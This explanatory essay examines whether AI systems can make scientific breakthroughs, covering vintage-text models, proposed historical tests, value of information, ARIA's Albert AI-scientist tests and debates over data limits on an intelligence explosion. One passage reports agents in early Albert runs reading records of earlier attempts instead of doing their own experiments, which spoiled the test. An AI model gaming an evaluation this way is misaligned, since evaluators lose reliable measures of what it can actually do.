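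Shalyt and colleagues doubt that AI systems lack creativity, citing recent mathematical results such as the AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. They argue that new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which ones deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would accept, while a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. In July 2026, Shalyt and colleagues knew of no AI discovery in physics that rested on a new principle or a new mathematical framework.

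More data would not necessarily fix this. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of an article by Philip Ball in *Nature*, the model learned something about orbits. But when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each system, even though the data contained what the model needed to find the right one.

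### Models that have read only old books

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a direct test: train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity. Several groups have since trained "vintage" models on old text, but none has yet run a convincing version of this test.

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text from before 1900 to see whether it could come up with quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea that light comes in separate packets of energy.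 But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It usually imitated the style of old physics books without connecting the facts.

Even a success is hard to interpret, because the prompts gave Hla's model the lift. Einstein had to think of it himself and recognise that it mattered, which was the hardest step on Zahavy's account. The suggestion about pulses is also weak evidence by itself, because a model that gives many answers will sometimes produce a phrase that sounds right to readers who already know the theory. A fairer measure would count how often the model gives such answers and test whether it can derive anything from them.

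*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. In April 2026 it was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. It can't take Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already 15 years old at its cutoff. The developers suggest testing instead whether such a model could come up with later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 description of a universal computing machine, but they report no results for this.

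Researchers tested whether vintage models, whose training text was written before digital computers existed, could learn to program. Each model saw several example Python programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. In one case, a model saw a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote a correct decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All of the correct answers were either one simple line or small changes to an example. Larger vintage models did better but remained far behind models of the same design trained on the modern web.

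Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is hard because libraries record wrong dates and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such material, but an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his first term. Knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War also got into the 13-billion-parameter version. Modern models also helped to train talkie to hold a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during training, and the final stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. If talkie did predict a discovery from the 1930s, its developers would first have to show that its training hadn't included information about that discovery.

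Failure is no easier to interpret, because these models are small. A modern model with 13 billion parameters can explain general relativity because it was trained on text about it, but nobody would expect it to invent a comparable theory. When a vintage model of that size fails, the most likely reason is that it reasons poorly, whether or not the old evidence was sufficient. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 120 times as much text as talkie was trained on. Much of talkie's text is also full of errors from automatic scanning. In the developers' experiments, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

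Larger vintage models will help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Developers would need large gains in data efficiency for a model trained on that text to reason as well as today's best. Ensembles and strong regularization have produced such gains in small experiments. Developers could also use mathematics problems with checkable answers to train the model to reason, since these need not contain any modern physics.

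### Designing a fairer test

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another way around the shortage of old text: invent a world with its own hidden laws and give an AI system observations from it. Researchers could then use a current model at full strength, because no book describes those laws. They could also control exactly how much evidence the system gets and check in advance whether it is enough to single out one theory. But people choose the laws, and if they choose neat ones, a system that always guesses the neatest theory will do better than it would in the real world.

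Shalyt and colleagues point out that failure could be informative too. If AI systems can find hidden laws in invented worlds and rediscover old theories, but produce nothing comparable in present-day physics, the reason may be that the remaining theories are too complicated to find this way or cannot be tested with current equipment.

In May 2026 five researchers proposed detailed rules for a historical test called the Einstein Test. Experts choose a past breakthrough without telling the developers which one, and collect everything people knew before it for the AI system to train on. The experts then describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. This rule would exclude a prompt like Hla's lift. The system passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The researchers hope that success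 would indicate which systems might make new breakthroughs, though they leave open how many past discoveries a system should have to reproduce.

The rules also let the system ask for experimental results. The experts supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If an experiment was not feasible at the time, the system can propose another, and the experts arrange for it to be done. This makes the test more like real science, but a pass would not necessarily show that the evidence available in 1911 was enough. A system that reached general relativity after asking for a photograph of an eclipse would have shown that it can do research, but it would have relied on new evidence.

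## When is a new observation worth more than further thought?

A doctor is considering a treatment that has a 60% chance of helping a patient and a 40% chance of doing harm. Suppose the benefit is worth 100 points, the harm costs 100, and doing nothing is worth 0. On average, treating the patient now is worth

$$0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 100 = 20$$

If a perfect test could show in advance which would happen, the doctor would treat the patient only if it predicted a good outcome. That gains 100 points 60% of the time and loses nothing otherwise, an average gain of 60. The test is therefore worth up to 40 points, a figure decision theorists call the value of information. If the money, pain and delay involved outweigh that benefit, the doctor should decide without the test.

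Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test is right with probability $q$, both when the treatment would help and when it would harm, a doctor who follows it can expect $100q - 40$ points.

| How often the test is right | Expected points | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 (the doctor ignores the test) | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 30 |
| 100% | 60 | 40 |

A test that is right 55% of the time is worthless here, although it provides some Shannon information. Even after a bad result, the treatment would still have a 55% chance of helping, so the doctor would still give it.

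Further thought can be valued in the same way. Suppose the doctor has read only half of the patient's records, and the rest are equally likely to raise the 60% to 90% or lower it to 30%. At 90%, treatment is worth 80 points. At 30%, it would lose 40, so the doctor would do nothing and get 0. The average is 40 points, which is 20 more than the doctor would expect without reading the rest. A perfect test would then add another 20 on average. Reading costs less than most tests, so it makes sense to read first.

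If 60% is the best estimate the evidence allows, another week of thought is worth nothing, while a perfect test is still worth 40 points.

An observation is worth more when it informs many decisions. If the treatment either helps everyone or harms everyone, a single conclusive trial before treating 10,000 patients is worth up to 400,000 points.

### How can anyone tell that the data have run out?

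In practice, the doctor doesn't know whether 60% is the best possible estimate or just the best one so far. One way to find out is to give the same data to many capable people, let them use any method they like, and see whether anyone does much better than the rest.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment, the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a study of families who had a child in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also spoke to teachers, tested the children and visited their homes. This gave 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

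The task was to predict six things about each family when the child was 15. These were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The 160 teams that took part saw the outcomes for half of the families. The organisers used families from the other half to score the predictions:

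$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the team's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting $\bar{y}$ for every family scores 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average every time. For a score of 0.05, it was 2.5% smaller.

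Salganik and colleagues also tried a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. This model did only slightly worse than the best team's model and better than many of the others.

For each outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. Low accuracy alone would produce much of this pattern, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the teams had all reached the same limit. When little is predictable, a sensible method keeps its predictions close to the average, so any two sensible methods will make similar predictions. Suppose two methods each score 0.2 and their predictions are unrelated. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the predictions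 will typically differ by 0.63 from each other and by 0.89 from the truth.

A simple average of those two unrelated methods would score 0.3. But when Salganik and colleagues combined the teams' predictions in the real challenge, the results did not improve substantially. The teams had probably found mostly the same patterns, unlike the language models in the ensembles of Kim and colleagues.

Agreement among the 160 teams suggests a ceiling, because if the records contained much more usable information, at least one team would probably have found some of it. But they could all have missed the same thing, as professional Go players did for decades.

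Even if the teams did reach a ceiling, the challenge doesn't show what caused it. They had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, which made it hard to tell real patterns from accidental ones. More families might have helped. The data also lacked genetic and geographic information, which the organisers had removed to protect privacy. And the earlier records may have contained no sign of some events after the age of 9, such as the closure of a parent's workplace.

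Researchers can separate these causes to some extent. If accuracy is still rising when they train on all the training families instead of half, more families of the same kind would probably improve it further. If it has levelled off, they can add a new kind of measurement for a few hundred families and see whether accuracy improves. They can also measure the outcome twice to help estimate how much of the error comes from random mistakes in people's answers about their own lives, which no model can predict.

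### Choosing the next experiment

Teams in the Fragile Families Challenge couldn't ask the families any more questions. Scientists usually can make new observations, and have to decide which are worth making. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, tested whether AI systems can do this. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built a program there called Albert, which ARIA introduced in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (June 2026).

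Albert divides a scientist's work among several AI agents. One makes the first observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, a third picks the most useful experiment, and a fourth carries it out with simulated instruments. They repeat this until the third agent decides that the theory is complete or 24 hours have passed. If the records get too long, a fifth agent condenses them.

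The main test has five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so a language model can't recall them from its training text. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) keeps the details secret so that they don't end up in the training data of later models. It reports these results for the two newest models tested:

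| World | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 rules | 2 rules |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

The chemistry result is evidence against some sceptics' view that language models can find only simple variations on rules they have already seen. However, people invented the rules and may have made them more familiar than they intended. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and both companies have since released newer models, so current scores are probably higher.

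The scoring was generous in two ways. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in one run has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a model could gain by listing extra guesses, but it gave no credit for partly correct rules.

When Albert misses a rule, the score doesn't show whether it chose the wrong experiments or misread the results of the right ones. Researchers could find out by giving Albert's records to a stronger model that can't run experiments. If that model finds the rule, Albert already had enough observations and needed better analysis.

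In early runs, agents sometimes read the records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. This was sensible, because reading old results takes less work than producing new ones. But it spoiled the test, so ARIA now blocks access to the records.

In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into a material with the highest possible quality, up to 100 points, and each experiment reduced Albert's final score. The compounds interact in unexpected ways, and there are 780 possible pairs, plus larger mixtures. Albert should run another experiment only if the expected improvement in quality is greater than the reduction in score.

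Some versions of Albert could also write programs to analyse the results and suggest the next mixture. Others could keep general advice about strategy from earlier runs. Across 50 attempts with each version and model, these additions helped surprisingly little. In some runs the agent wrote a useful search program, but in others it spent most of the run fixing one that didn't work. Extra computing between experiments helps only if it improves the choice of experiment, and it often failed to do so in these runs.

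### How far can AI advance without waiting for the world?

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how often AI systems will have to wait for new observations. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed five things that limit what greater intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. The need for data limits particle physicists, for example, who have many clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Despite these limits, Amodei expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

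That is about a tenfold acceleration, which faster thinking alone is unlikely to achieve. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop. Four are spent thinking and planning, and six waiting to see how cells, animals and patients respond. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. To finish in one, it would also have to remove five years of waiting, for instance by running experiments side by side or finding early signs that a drug works. Amodei's forecast therefore assumes that better reasoning can make most biological observations faster or unnecessary. This is plausible for much laboratory work, but less so for diseases that develop over decades.

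David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who invented Dyna, put more weight on new observations. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that AI systems are exhausting what they can learn from human data. They said future systems should instead act over long periods and learn from the results, with rewards based on measurements such as a person's heart rate or exam marks.

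One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more with the help of a proof checker. But the checker only applied known rules, whereas a heart rate is an observation. Silver and Sutton's conclusion depends on the world providing enough informative feedback at a reasonable cost. A proof checker can return millions of results a day, while it might take years to find out whether a program's health advice had prevented a heart attack. A heart rate is quick to measure, but it's only a rough guide to whether the advice was good.

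### Reed and Davidson on missing data

The most detailed dispute is about what will happen once AI systems can do AI research without human help. They might start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI researchers builds a better one and progress keeps speeding up. Tom Reed and Tom Davidson disagree about whether this would soon produce AI systems that are superhuman at nearly everything.

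Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. Programmers leave behind the code itself, but people who negotiate a treaty or raise money for a company mostly leave descriptions and advice. Better data efficiency won't help if there are no data. Reed doesn't expect simulation to supply the missing data either, because a market's response depends on what millions of people want, and some of that information doesn't exist until they have something to choose between.

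The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept. If this can happen with code, an AI system that uses tests of leadership or salesmanship to improve itself could go much further wrong without anyone in the data centre noticing.

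Reed's conclusion depends on the assumption that the necessary data don't exist and that only using AI throughout the economy can produce them. That assumption is too strong for some of the examples. Reed notes that the language model Claude writes well about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. But Dominion has exact rules, so a program could practise by playing against itself. Reed's own failures at Twilight Imperium, a 12-hour board game about rival empires, fit the argument better. Plans Reed made alone failed within minutes because the other players didn't behave as expected. Diplomacy programs had a similar problem when they had learned only from each other.

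Davidson replies in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that today's training methods are the wrong guide. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both. Similarly, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first developed for text and later worked for images, sound and robot control. Davidson expects AIs doing research in a data centre to find an algorithm that learns as efficiently as people do.

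The data for most jobs could then come quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI system would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Davidson guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion.

This argument assumes that an algorithm developed mainly on digital tasks will also work on physical and social ones, and that companies will share their records. Davidson suggests that developers test the algorithm on very different digital tasks and a few real ones. Reed doubts that they could pick the best algorithm without a large and varied set of real problems. Davidson's examples show that learning algorithms can transfer widely, but all of them succeeded, so they don't show how often such algorithms fail.

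Three hundred years of experience recorded in four months would also contain no outcome that takes longer than four months to appear, and adding cameras wouldn't change that. The recordings would show a manager hiring someone, but not whether that person was still doing good work three years later. Old company records could supply some of the missing outcomes, if the companies had kept them.

Reed also expects practical delays. In Transformer's account of the dispute, Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, it would take months to collect enough recordings, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and developers would have to work out how to use this kind of data. Sceptics point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety limits how quickly each new version can gain experience.

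Davidson accepts that shortages of data will slow AI research. AI systems know today's methods from millions of articles, discussions and programs that people wrote, but none will exist for a method that an AI system has just invented. Human experts can raise the quality of training data only up to their own level, after which AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves. Davidson thinks such problems would make each step take longer than it otherwise would, but each would still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

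Progress can keep accelerating despite missing data if the delays are proportional to the length of each step. Suppose successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months, halving each time. If missing data make each step 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But if each step instead adds a fixed six-month wait for outside results, they take 18, 12 and 9 months and never get below six. Such waits may be few in AI research, where most experiments run on computers, but they are much harder to avoid in medicine or car manufacturing.

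### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that AI needs far more data than people do, and he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast mainly because of how quickly AI has come to solve famous problems in mathematics.

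Patel argues that AI research is even better suited than mathematics to this kind of progress. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models more capable. An AI system can find that out by trying many combinations of known ideas and measuring the results. Patel reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years before its publication in 2017. If so, the field already had the ideas it needed for a major discovery but hadn't yet combined them.

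AI research is still empirical, because nobody can calculate in advance how well a new design will learn. But its observations come from training runs, which an AI system can start from inside a data centre. These runs take computing power and time, though far less time than a clinical trial. Patel's first forecast, about AI researchers, therefore depends on whether measurements available inside a data centre are good guides to real improvement. The second, about every other field, also depends on something like Davidson's assumption that better learning algorithms will transfer.

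In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Cindy Wu objects that defining a measure AI systems can't exploit is most of the work and requires its own data. Patel answers that loss on held-out text is such a measure. Others could be how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly a system trained only on material from before 1700 works out general relativity.

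Loss is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how a system handles situations that the text doesn't cover. The video game is a better test, because the system has to learn from new observations as it plays. The test with old texts is flawed because nobody in 1700 had made the observations of Mercury's orbit and of light that Einstein relied on. A system that failed might have reasoned well from the evidence it had.

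Patel also argues that AI researchers can produce the data they need. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. According to Patel, most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, work that requires no expertise outside machine learning.

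This is good evidence that developers had been using existing text poorly. But the newer datasets also drew on more of the web, so part of the gain may have come from new observations. The tests were fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. The result also doesn't show how much filtering can still improve. Once developers have removed the bad text, filtering can't improve the rest, which is close to Davidson's point about human-made data.

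So far, a limit on data has evidently not stopped OpenAI's models from getting better at predicting code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. From 2022 until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Code is the kind of material that AI companies can most easily generate and check, so the same acceleration may not appear in subjects that depend on outside observations.

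Forecasters still disagree after seeing much of the same evidence. In November 2026 Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI systems that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
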